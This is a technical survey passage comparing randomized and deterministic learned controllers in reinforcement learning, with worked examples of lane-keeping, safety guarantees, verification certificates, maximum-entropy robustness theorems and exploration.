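# Randomness in Learned Controllers: Safety Benefits and Verification Costs

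## Randomized controllers and the guarantees asked of them

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's observed state into an action. A training algorithm sets the rule's details. In reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error guided by a reward, researchers call the rule a policy. Learned controllers already run real hardware. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained some in simulation and then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

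Many learned controllers are random, so they can take different actions in the same state. Some researchers value this for exploration, robustness and caution. Others object that it increases the number of situations the machine can reach, all of which a safety proof has to cover. The strength of this objection depends on where the randomness enters and exactly what the proof has to show.

### A car in its lane

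Let x be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, positive to the right. Several times a second a controller reads x and outputs a steering correction u, while wind and bumps add a push w. The next position is

x' = f(x, u, w), here simply x' = x + u + w.

A real car's state would include heading and speed, but position is enough here. Suppose w stays between -0.1 and 0.1, every run starts within 0.4 of the centre, and the car is out of its lane once it is more than 0.9 from the centre. The controller and car form a closed loop, since each action affects the next state and therefore the next action.

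A deterministic controller always gives the same action in the same state. An example is the rule u = −0.5x, which halves the error at every step. A randomized controller maps the state to a probability distribution over actions and samples an action from it. A deterministic controller is the special case where all the probability is on one action.

### Where the randomness comes from

The most common source of randomness is action sampling. If the car has only three options (left, straight, right), the network gives each a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 5 and 0 become probabilities of about 4.7, 94.6 and 0.6 percent. Because an exponential is never zero, every action keeps some probability, including the bad ones. For continuous steering, the usual choice is a Gaussian, or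 bell curve. OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial *Part 1* defines the action as a mean that the network computes, plus a standard deviation times a random number z. A randomized version of the lane-keeper would be u = −0.5x + 0.1z. Engineers often have the deployed controller take only the most probable action, called the mode, which for a Gaussian is the mean.

The network's weights can also be random. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on the training data by Bayes' rule to get a posterior. To act, the controller draws a set of weights from the posterior and runs the resulting network, which is deterministic. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021), the controller redraws its weights for every action. If it instead drew them once at the start of a trip and kept them, the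 car would behave deterministically during that trip but could behave differently on the next.

Some randomness exists only during training. A deterministic controller does not explore on its own, so its designers usually add noise, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) add noise to either the actions or the network's parameters, then switch it off before deployment. The parameter version resembles a Bayesian neural network, but its distribution is used to search for good parameters and need not represent the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

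The controller's randomness is separate from noise in the environment. The gusts w remain when the controller is deterministic, so the closed loop is still random. Lechner's slides, *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, classify problems by whether the controller and the system are each deterministic or random. Lechner marks the case with no randomness as "solved", in quotation marks, and leaves the case with both kinds for future work. A Bayesian neural network can also serve as a model of the car rather than as its controller. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses one to predict how a system will move, then computes controllers for that system.

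Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. For example, the grip of the tyres on a particular road is a fixed number that the designer does not know, and more data would narrow it down. The next gust of wind is a matter of chance, and even a thousand hours of driving data will not predict it. Gusts partly cancel over a trip, but a wrong belief about grip is wrong in the same direction at every step.

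### Four guarantees

| Guarantee | The claim, for the lane-keeping car |
|---|---|
| Sure | No possible run leaves the lane |
| Almost-sure | A run leaves the lane with probability 0 |
| Probabilistic | A run leaves the lane with probability at most δ, say 1 percent |
| Expected-cost | The average number of steps outside the lane per run is at most d |

Lechner and colleagues count a run as possible if each of its actions lies in the support of the controller's distribution, meaning the set of actions the distribution can produce. The support of a Gaussian is the whole number line. With u = −0.5x + 0.1z, a car at the centre of the lane in still air leaves the lane on the next step if z is above 9 or below −9. The probability is about 2 in 10^19, too small for any fleet to observe, but the sure guarantee is still false because such a run is possible.

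The claims also need different assumptions about the wind. A sure guarantee needs a hard limit on gusts. If gusts have no limit, no controller for this car, deterministic or randomized, can provide that guarantee. The other three claims need a probability distribution for the gusts.

For safety, sure and almost-sure guarantees differ little in most continuous systems. If some possible run enters the unsafe region, slightly different random draws lead there too, and together those draws have positive probability, so the almost-sure guarantee fails too. The exceptions are edge cases, such as a run that touches the boundary at a single point. The difference matters more for claims about what must eventually happen. Suppose a car is off-centre, and its controller flips a fair coin at each step and steers back only on heads. The car returns to the centre with probability 1, even though an endless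 series of tails is possible. Lechner's slides prove an almost-sure guarantee of this kind, that a system with random disturbances reaches a target region with probability 1.

Expected-cost guarantees are the most common in safe reinforcement learning, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe them as concerning average safety and say that the stricter probability-1 versions usually reduce reward. An expected-cost limit doesn't distinguish rare, long violations from frequent, short ones. A controller that leaves the lane for 100 steps on one trip in a thousand and another that leaves it for a single step on one trip in ten both average 0.1 steps outside per trip, so both meet a limit of 0.1. Neither has a sure guarantee, and with δ at 1 percent, only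 the controller with the rare, long excursions meets the probabilistic guarantee. If the expected-cost limit is tightened to 0.05, that controller fails it but still meets the probabilistic guarantee.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a similar example in a toy problem. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. Under a hard limit of five units of damage, the best controller goes left five times and then right, so it always does exactly five units. It has to count, so its state includes the damage so far. Under a limit c on expected damage, the best controller goes left with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5, this probability is 5/6 and the average damage is again five, but a run does more than five units of damage with probability (5/6)⁶, or about one in three.

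A bound on expected cost can still give a bound on probability. The probability of ever leaving the lane is at most the expected number of steps outside it, so keeping that number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. Mestres and colleagues use this relationship by giving each unsafe step a cost slightly below 1 and each safe step a small negative cost, chosen so that an expected total of zero or less implies the probability they want. In their experiments, the probabilistic constraint itself tended to stall learning, and they trained on a smoothed form of this cost. A controller can meet the probability bound without meeting the bound on expected steps, as the controller with rare long excursions shows.

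How small δ should be depends on the number of machines deployed. Lechner and colleagues object to a 99.9 percent guarantee for a self-driving car because manufacturers may deploy millions of them. If the guarantee applies to each car separately, a million cars could include a thousand unsafe ones.

### Reachable sets, invariant sets and certificates

A proof of a sure guarantee must cover infinitely many runs. The reachable set is the set of all states the closed loop can enter from the permitted starting states. Under u = −0.5x, a car that starts within 0.4 of the centre is within 0.3 after one step, then within 0.25, and the bound keeps shrinking towards 0.2. The reachable set therefore lies within 0.4 of the centre, well inside the lane, so the guarantee holds.

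Verification tools usually cannot compute this set exactly for a neural network, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays in the lane, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the car may be unsafe or the estimate may be too loose. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that in closed loops this looseness grows with the number of steps. Checking the network one decision at a time is also not enough, because small errors that are harmless at each step can add up over a long run.

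An invariant set avoids following the runs step by step. It is a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside. To prove safety, Lechner and colleagues look for one with these properties:

- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in it, every action the controller can produce leads back into it.

It follows by induction that no run of any length is unsafe. Such a set is a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties prove a safety claim. For the deterministic lane-keeper, the set of all positions within 0.4 is a certificate.

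Once the Gaussian term is added, no set of positions inside the lane is invariant, because some draw takes the car out of any such set. If the designer cuts z off at 2 in either direction, the next position is at most half the old distance plus 0.3, and the positions within 0.6 of the centre form an invariant set, up from 0.4 without the noise. The car is then surely safe even though it is still randomized, so the Gaussian's unbounded support rules out the sure guarantee here. Lechner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Bayesian networks, which they say are usually "unsafe by default", and they respond by confining the weights to a safe set.

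### Random bits and seeds

A computer makes a random choice by computing with random bits, so a randomized controller is a deterministic function of the state and the bits. OpenAI's formula for the Gaussian has this form, with z as the extra input. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) states the general result, the noise-outsourcing lemma: under very mild conditions, a random output that depends on an input can be written as a function of that input and one independent Gaussian number. The function need not be continuous, so a verification tool may not be able to handle it.

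Written this way, the closed loop is x' = f(x, g(x, ε), w), where g is the deterministic function and ε is the bits. A proof of a sure guarantee treats ε as another disturbance, like the wind. In practice, ε differs from the wind because the designer can shrink, record or remove it.

In practice the bits come from a generator that computes a long sequence from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, which makes testing much easier. *PEGASUS* (2013), a method for finding controllers in simulation, relies on this. Its simulator takes random numbers from outside instead of generating them, which turns a problem with random transitions into one with deterministic transitions. On a physical robot, a seed is not enough to repeat a run. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Retriever*, a software framework for robots, promise exact replay only if the log contains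 the inputs each module consumed, the timing and the random outputs.

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but does not by itself make the proof smaller. If the car's software takes a new seed from the clock at every start, a test with seed 42 covers one sequence of draws, and the car on the road will use others. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. The proof becomes smaller only if the deployed car always uses the seed that the verifier assumed, and the verified model includes the generator and its current position in the sequence. The controller is then deterministic on this enlarged state, and the verifier has to consider only one sequence of draws. The proof must still account for varying wind, and its result holds only for that seed.

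### Two kinds of burden, three positions

Critics who write that randomness adds to the burden of verification can mean that the strongest true guarantee is now weaker, or that the same guarantee still holds but is harder to prove. With untruncated Gaussian steering, the sure guarantee is false and so cannot be proved. With z cut off at 2, the car is surely safe, but the verifier must check every combination of state and draw. That is easy with one draw per step, but a Bayesian network adds an input for every uncertain weight, and Lechner and colleagues note that most verification methods were built for deterministic networks and do not carry over readily.

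Exact verification is NP-hard for common types of neural network, even deterministic ones, which in practice means that the worst cases take exponentially long. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that compute reachable sets work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, while statistical methods scale better but give weaker guarantees. Learned certificates must also be verified, and Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

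Harder verification and reduced safety are easy to confuse, because an engineer who lacks the resources to prove a sure guarantee may settle for a probabilistic one. The published claim is then weaker, although the controller is no less safe. The randomness itself has reduced safety only if the sure guarantee is false.

Researchers have drawn three practical conclusions:

- Keep the randomness, because it helps against adversaries, breaks symmetries and manages trade-offs, uses that Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list before proving probabilistic guarantees for such controllers.
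- Remove it before deployment, because random controllers often lack robustness, safety and traceability, as Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, hold.
- Limit it, so that the controller can draw only from a set that satisfies the safety constraints, the approach of *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019).

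## The case that randomness makes a controller safer

Researchers who want to keep the randomness argue that a controller that has learned only one way to do its job fails when something blocks that way, and no simulation includes every obstacle, load and fault that a machine will meet. A controller that has practised many ways, and still uses them, may still succeed. These researchers also argue that a machine has to vary its actions to learn what they do, and that a controller built on a wrong model of its machine is dangerous.

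### Training for variety

The robustness argument has its fullest form in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards the controller for being random as well as for doing its task. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the controller takes action a with probability π(a), the entropy of its choice is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The car that steers left, straight or right with probabilities of about 4.7, 94.6 and 0.6 percent has an entropy of about 0.23, using natural logarithms. The most that three options allow is about 1.10.

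Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the controller with the highest expected total reward. The maximum entropy version maximises

J = expected sum over all steps of (reward + α × entropy of the action).

The coefficient α, also called the temperature, sets how much reward the controller should give up for variety. At α = 0, at least one of the best controllers is deterministic, as long as the controller observes the full state. At any α above zero, the best controller gives every action some probability. It spreads its choices widely in states where several actions lead to similar rewards, but takes the best action almost every time in states where that action is far better than the rest.

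### The worst case over rewards

Many researchers had suspected that controllers trained to act with some randomness cope better with unexpected changes. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved two theorems supporting this, one for changes in rewards and one for changes in physics.

The reward theorem describes a game in which the designer fixes the controller's probabilities and an imagined adversary then picks the most damaging reward function from a permitted set. The adversary sees the probabilities but not the individual draws. With α set to 1, the controller's average reward in this worst case equals J, so maximising J also finds the controller with the highest worst-case average reward.

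Their example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two options. Option 1 pays 2 and option 2 pays 1. In the simplest version of the game, the adversary has to add a bonus u₁ to the first payout and u₂ to the second, and the bonuses must satisfy

e^(−u₁) + e^(−u₂) ≤ 1.

One bonus can be close to zero only if the other is very large, so the adversary gives the larger bonus to the option the controller takes less often. If the controller takes option 1 with probability p, the most damaging bonuses are −log p for option 1 and −log(1 − p) for option 2. The controller's average bonus then equals its entropy, so the worst case is reward plus entropy.

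| Probability of option 1 | Average at the original payouts | Payouts after the adversary's move | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2 and arbitrarily large | 2.00 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 2.31 and 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.69 and 1.69 | 2.19 |

Always taking option 1 is best under the original rewards, but in the game it earns only 2, because the adversary puts the whole bonus on option 2, which the controller never takes. The controller gets its best worst-case result by taking option 1 with probability p = e²/(e² + e), about 73 percent. The adversary's best reply then makes both options give the same reward, so the controller cannot gain by shifting its probabilities.

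This adversary never lowers a payout, which may seem odd. Raising the limit on the sum in the condition from 1 to 2 permits the original payouts and some lower ones. Every worst case then drops by log 2, about 0.69, so the ranking of the three controllers stays the same.

### The worst case over physics

Machines meet changed physics more often than changed rewards: a heavier load, a slippery floor, a box in the way. In the second theorem the adversary changes the probabilities of the next state, and the designer has to train on a pessimistic version of the reward. For runs of T steps and a reward r that is always positive, the pessimistic reward is

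r̄ = (1/T) log r + entropy of the next state.

The logarithm makes low rewards costly, since a fall from 1 to 0.1 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 1. The entropy term favours places where the next state is already hard to predict, which leaves the adversary less to exploit. If the noise is the same everywhere, as with the lane-keeping car's gusts, this term is a constant and the designer can ignore it. Elsewhere it requires some knowledge of the system's dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine then prove that

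worst-case total reward ≥ T × exp(J),

where J uses the pessimistic reward and the physics of the training environment.

The adversary has a limited budget for changing the physics. A change uses a lot of the budget if it makes unlikely a transition that was likely in training. The limit applies to the average over runs, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. The budget equals the entropy of the controller's actions plus the entropy of the next state under the adversary's physics, summed over the run. With discrete actions and states, it is therefore at least the number of steps, T, times the average action entropy. For the car, with an entropy of 0.23 per step, that is at least 23 over 100 steps. For a deterministic controller, this lower bound is zero.

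This is the most direct mathematical support for the view that randomness makes a controller more robust, because a more random controller's guarantee covers more changed worlds. But the guarantee isn't necessarily better in each of them. If the extra randomness lowers the reward in training, J falls and the guaranteed minimum falls with it.

### Blocked routes and shifted holes

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the idea in simulation with the pusher task, in which a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. They trained controllers without obstacles and then placed three small blocks across the direct path. A controller trained with almost no entropy bonus always used the same route and hit the blocks nearly every time. The entropy-trained controller had learned many routes and often went around the blocks, though some of its runs still failed.

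The peg insertion test was harder because the disturbance was adversarial. A search algorithm looked for the shift of the hole that most hurt each controller's performance. Both controllers succeeded almost every time under small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained controller inserted the peg, and beyond that neither did.

In the navigation experiment, the benefit came from randomness in the right places, which the controller had to learn through training. A point has to cross a plane from the top left to the bottom right without entering certain regions, which carry a large penalty. The entropy-trained controller kept its randomness low while it passed these regions and increased it in the second half of the run. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, this controller often found a way round, while the deterministic controller always collided. Adding independent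 Gaussian noise to the deterministic controller's actions also got it past the obstacle, but made it enter the penalised regions.

Other tests varied the amount of randomness. All the controllers did well when the puck was not displaced, but when the researchers displaced it 20 steps into a run, only the controller with the largest α still did well under the larger displacements. On walking and running tasks with altered body masses, training with a large α was at least competitive with two methods built for robustness, which train the controller against an opponent.

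The comparisons do not isolate the effect of acting randomly. The main text compares soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains with an entropy bonus, with TD3, which trains a deterministic controller. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so a gap between them could have several causes. For the pusher, an appendix describes a cleaner comparison that runs the same SAC code with the entropy weight α at 0.01 and at 0.00001. But changing α affects both how the controller learns and how it acts after training. Running the entropy-trained controller past the same blocks, but always taking its most likely action, would show how much of the benefit depends on sampling during use.

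### How far the robustness results reach

Engineers usually start with a set of disturbances, such as gusts up to a certain strength, and ask whether a controller can handle all of them. The theorems instead start with a trained controller, and the set of disturbances they cover depends on that controller. Eysenbach and Levine point out that these sets differ from the standard ones in robust control, and that entropy-trained controllers may not be robust against the standard ones.

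The paper's worked example shows how little the entropy floor can cover. In a one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise, the adversary raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to √2 and shifts every next state by β. This uses β²/2 plus about 5.6 of the budget per step. Actions range from −10 to 10, so their entropy is at most log 20, or about 3.0. The floor therefore can't cover this change even when β is zero. The rest has to come from the other part of the budget, the unpredictability of the adversary's own physics. Shifting the states without adding noise would require an infinite budget. For the lane-keeping car, a steady crosswind on top of unchanged gusts is this kind of disturbance.

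The coefficient α is also hard to choose. Robustness to changed physics appeared only at fairly large values, but a larger α can reduce robustness to changed rewards. At a general α, the bandit's condition becomes e^(−u₁/α) + e^(−u₂/α) ≤ 1, so a higher α forces the adversary to give larger bonuses. For a fixed training reward, the guarantee then covers a smaller set of rewards, which Eysenbach and Levine call "somewhat surprising".

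Tests with noisy sensors also gave mixed results. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports how much performance controllers of two chaotic systems lost when their observations were noisy. In both systems, raising the entropy coefficient used in training reduced this drop in performance, up to an intermediate value. Beyond that value, controllers of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, became even more robust, but controllers of the other system, abbreviated KS in the study, became less robust.

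A large entropy bonus can also lead a controller to learn the wrong behaviour. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this argument for control problems, and a small example shows how it can happen. A vehicle can take a narrow route, where only one of ten manoeuvres avoids a crash and that one earns 2, or a wide route, where all ten are harmless and each earns 1. The wide route also collects an entropy bonus of α log 10. With α = 1, the wide route is worth about 3.3 to the trained controller and the narrow one only 2, so the controller takes the higher-earning narrow route on about 21 percent of trips. With α = 0.1, it does so almost always. In this example the mistake only lowers reward. If the narrow route were the safe one and the wide route led somewhere dangerous, the same bonus would make the vehicle less safe.

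The main limitation for safety is that both theorems concern average reward, which can hide rare crashes. Of the four guarantees, they come closest to an expected-cost guarantee, and only if the designer includes the safety cost in the reward. They do not quantify the probability of an unsafe run.

### Sampling when the data are thin

More direct evidence on safety comes from offline learning, where a controller learns from recorded runs without trying actions itself. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action. Its inputs are recent states and actions, a target for the remaining reward and a limit on the remaining safety cost. An operator can ask, for example, for 80 more units of reward with at most 10 more violations.

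Their standard version outputs a Gaussian distribution and samples the action from it. For comparison, they replaced this output head with a deterministic one. Simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" had to move fast between two boundaries or move in circles inside a safe zone. The costs below are fractions of the permitted cost, so anything above 1 breaks the limit. Each figure is an average over 60 runs, 20 for each of three training seeds.

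| Task | Cost with the random head | Cost with the deterministic head |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| Car-Run | 0.45 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Drone-Run | 0.58 | 1.36 |
| Average | 0.72 | 4.55 |

The random head had a lower cost than the deterministic head on all five tasks and stayed within the limit on each. Car-Run accounts for most of the difference between the average costs. Without it, the averages would be about 0.79 for the random head and 1.30 for the deterministic head, still on opposite sides of the limit. The deterministic head earned slightly more reward (86.0 against 83.0, on a scale from the worst to the best recorded run), so part of its higher cost may come from trading some safety for reward.

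When Liu and colleagues removed the entropy bonus but kept the random head, the average cost barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.74, so the bonus was not responsible for the low cost. The random head was not sufficient on its own. The average cost rose to 1.54 without a second technique, which adds training examples showing the controller what to do when the requested reward and cost are incompatible.

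Liu and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. Suppose a controller has three actions with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, and the recorded data contain only the first two. Since reward rises from the first action to the second and neither is harmful, the controller may wrongly conclude that the third is the best and safe. A deterministic controller then takes the third action every time, at a cost of 10. A controller that chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, for an expected cost of 5.

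In this example, randomness helps meet a limit on average harm but does little to keep a whole run safe. Over ten such decisions, the randomized controller takes the harmful action half as often on average as the deterministic one, but it avoids that action throughout in only about one run in a thousand. If the controller's first choice is safe and only its second is harmful, sampling introduces harm that the deterministic controller avoids. Sampling therefore helps when a controller's confident choices are worse than its alternatives, which is plausible where data are missing but is not true in general.

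Swapping the heads may also have changed more than the sampling. Transformers of this type with a deterministic head usually train on squared error, while the Gaussian head trains on the probability it gives to the recorded actions and learns a variance for each situation. This difference in training could by itself change the average action. The ablation is good evidence that the random head made this method safer on average, but weaker evidence that sampling was the cause.

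### Varying actions to learn

Randomness can help a designer learn how a system responds to control. Suppose the designer of the lane-keeping car doesn't know how it responds to steering. The next position is ax + bu + w, with a and b unknown, and the controller always uses u = −0.5x. If a and b are both 1, the next position is 0.5x + w. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, it is again 0.5x + w. The designer can't tell these two cars apart however long they drive under this rule, yet they need different steering. Adding noise, so that u = −0.5x + 0.1z, lets the designer distinguish them, because a draw of z = 1 moves the first car an extra 0.1 metres and the second only 0.08.

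Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, use this ambiguity to derive a limit on every learning algorithm. In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the cost is quadratic. The learner doesn't know the linear function, and its regret is its extra cost over T steps compared with the best fixed linear controller. A learner that stays too close to one good controller cannot rule out nearby systems that need a different one, so it has to deviate, which adds to its regret. Regret must therefore grow at least in proportion to √T, whether or not the algorithm is random.

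Plain noise is enough to reach this limit. The algorithm works in periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a period, it estimates the system from the data so far, computes the controller that would be optimal if the estimate were exact, and adds Gaussian noise to that controller's actions. If we ignore constants, noise with variance σ² adds τσ² to the loss over a period of τ steps, and errors in the estimate add about 1/σ². The sum is smallest at σ² = 1/√τ, where it equals 2√τ. For a period of 10,000 steps, this gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a loss of about 200 units, or 0.02 per step. Both the noise and the loss per step shrink as the periods lengthen.

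This is a strong result for random exploration, but Simchowitz and Foster stress that the setting is special. In general problems with discrete states, exploring with naive noise can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If success requires 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random choices find the sequence about once in a million tries. Their algorithm also must start with a controller that already stabilises the system. Regret is an accumulated cost, so low regret doesn't rule out a dangerous moment early on.

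Thompson sampling is a more targeted way to explore. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the machine it controls. It draws one model, acts as if that model were true, updates the distribution with what it observes, and repeats the process. Suppose a vehicle's controller gives 70 percent probability to strong brakes and 30 percent to weak ones, and the brakes are in fact weak. On the first trip it will probably drive as if they were strong. If each trip's data are three times as likely under weak brakes, the probability of weak brakes rises to 56 percent after one trip, 79 percent after two and 92 percent after three. The randomness fades as the learner becomes more certain, so the designer doesn't need to set a schedule for reducing it.

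A Bayesian neural network that draws its weights once per trip can explore in this way. Because it keeps one hypothesis throughout, it can carry out a long, coherent test that step-by-step noise would almost never produce. For LQR, researchers have proved that Thompson sampling has regret proportional to √T when the state is a single number, though Simchowitz and Foster note that the method is not computationally efficient in that setting. Thompson sampling is also not designed to be cautious, and in the example the vehicle learns that its brakes are weak by driving as if they were strong.

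Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, link the two parts of the case. They describe maximum entropy learning as Thompson sampling over whole courses of action, with more belief in those that bring higher reward. Their simplest example is a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A controller that always opens the same jar may never find the cookie. Suppose the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and the controller cannot remember earlier attempts. By their formula, the controller does best to open each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there. It therefore opens the left jar two times in three and needs 1.8 attempts on average. With memory, it could try left and then right, and would need only 1.2 on average.

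The same paper casts doubt on exploration as a reason for the entropy bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce random controllers, and many papers report results for a deterministic version of a controller trained with the bonus.

### Exploring by plan

The LQR argument requires actions to depart from the usual rule, but the departures need not be random. Steering 0.1 too far right on one step and 0.1 too far left on the next would also distinguish the two cars. Defenders of deterministic control can therefore accept that learning needs varied actions without accepting that the variation must be random.

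Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, show how a controller can plan its exploration. It uses model predictive control, which computes the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first part and then plans again. The model is a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, and only its last layer is Bayesian. The controller uses the posterior's mean and spread to put a band around each prediction, and never samples weights from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true output always stays inside these bands.

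While exploring, the controller looks for a plan that reaches states where the band is still wide, because measurements there are the most informative. The whole band must stay within the safety limits throughout the plan, and the plan must end in a set of states from which the controller can stay safe. The controller compares the cost of the best cautious plan with that of the best plan under optimistic assumptions. Once the two are close enough, learning more would reduce the cost little, so it stops exploring and pursues only the task. If conditions change and the gap widens again, it resumes exploring. Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system remains safe throughout, each exploration phase ends after a finite number of rounds, and the resulting cost is close to the optimum.

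They tested the method on a simulated district heating network, with δ at 1 percent. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heating station and had to keep the temperature at the most distant building within limits. It began with badly wrong values for the last layer, explored until about four in the morning and stayed within every limit during the simulated day. Heat production cost €7,207.62. It cost €7,199.90 with a controller that had an exact model of the system, so starting without that model and acting cautiously added less than €8. The usual practice of keeping the temperature constant cost €7,458.89.

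The result depends on strong assumptions. The controller knows every part of the network except the last layer, and has access to its internal state. The simulated plant was itself such a network, so the model had the right structure. Planning also took 1.6 seconds per step on average, four times as long as for the controller with full knowledge. That delay hardly matters for heating water, but it would matter for a drone. Noise injection needs neither a horizon nor an error band, which is a large part of its appeal where no good model exists. With a good model, planned exploration gives a stated probability that the machine stays safe while it learns, which the noise results of Simchowitz and Foster do not provide.

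## The case that guarantees call for deterministic controllers

Researchers who prefer deterministic controllers usually start from the sure guarantee. Sampling never achieves this guarantee where no deterministic controller could, and it often breaks the guarantee. Both facts follow from a short argument about the support of the controller's distribution.

### Every possible action counts

The support S(x) is the set of actions that a randomized controller can produce in state x. A sure guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, so an action that the controller takes once in a billion steps counts as much as one that it takes almost always. The verifier therefore has to treat the controller as one that may choose any action in S(x) at any step.

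Now take a deterministic controller g that stays within the same support, so that g(x) lies in S(x) for every state x. The randomized controller can reach every state that g can reach. The proof is by induction:

- Both controllers have the same permitted starting states.
- Suppose that g can reach a state x after some number of steps, and that the randomized controller can reach it too.
- From x, the controller g moves the system to f(x, g(x), w) for some disturbance w. The randomized controller could draw the same action and meet the same disturbance, so it can reach that next state as well.

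The randomized controller's reachable set therefore contains that of every such g, so if the randomized controller is surely safe, each g is too. This holds even if the controllers receive only a sensor reading instead of the full state, as long as g picks from the support for that reading.

With full observation, every state that the randomized controller can reach can also be reached by some deterministic controller within its support. Suppose a run ends in state y and visits some state twice. Removing the part between the two visits leaves a possible run that still ends in y, provided the same disturbances are possible at every step. Repeating this produces a run that visits no state twice, which a deterministic controller can copy by taking the same action in each state. Proving that a randomized controller is surely safe therefore amounts to proving it for every deterministic controller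 within its support, although the designer needs only one of them.

The argument does not apply to a deterministic controller that acts outside the support. Suppose a vehicle avoids an obstacle by steering left or right with equal probability. A designer who replaces the sampling with the average action gets a deterministic controller that drives straight into the obstacle. Going straight was never in the support, so the randomized controller's safety does not imply that this controller is safe. Nor does it imply that a deterministic controller trained from scratch is safe.

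The argument also concerns what can happen, not how often, so it does not settle probabilistic or expected-cost guarantees.

### How much noise a margin can absorb

Consider a system that drifts away from its target unless a controller corrects it:

x' = 1.2x + u + w.

Without control, the error grows by 20 percent per step. The disturbance w stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and the system is safe while x is within 0.3 of zero. The controller is u = −0.7x + e, where e is its random term. Substituting this gives

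x' = 0.5x + e + w.

Suppose e stays between −r and r. If x is within a distance R of zero, the next state is within 0.5R + r + 0.1. The positions within R form an invariant set if this is no larger than R, which requires

R ≥ (0.1 + r)/0.5.

No smaller radius works, because a run in which e and w both keep their largest values creeps towards exactly this distance.

| Largest noise r | Smallest invariant radius | Surely safe within 0.3? |
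|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Yes, with no margin left |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | No |

Each 0.01 of noise uses up 0.02 of the margin, because the controller removes only half of the error at each step, so the pushes accumulate. At r = 0.1, a system that starts at zero can move to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35.

This case also shows that an unsafe outcome can be possible but improbable. The deterministic rule u = −0.7x + 0.1 lies within the randomized controller's support at r = 0.1. Under a steady disturbance of 0.1, the rule leaves the safe region on the third step every time. If the randomized controller draws e uniformly, it is outside the region on the third step in about 2 percent of runs.

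Over infinite time, however, that difference disappears. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with independent random disturbances that can take any value in a closed and bounded set. It proves that a closed and bounded safe region contains an invariant set exactly when some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever. Since the controller's noise e counts as another disturbance, the theorem applies to the example if w is also random over its whole range. At r = 0.05, the system can stay safe forever with certainty. At r = 0.051, no invariant set fits inside the safe region, so the system eventually leaves with probability 1 from every start, though this may take extremely long. The shape of the noise distribution doesn't affect these results as long as its support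 stays the same.

### Gaussian noise over long runs

Now let e be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0125, so that the largest tolerable noise, 0.05, is four standard deviations. The worst case is a system at 0.3 with an outward disturbance of 0.1. Without noise, its next position would be 0.25, so it leaves only if e is above 0.05, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000.

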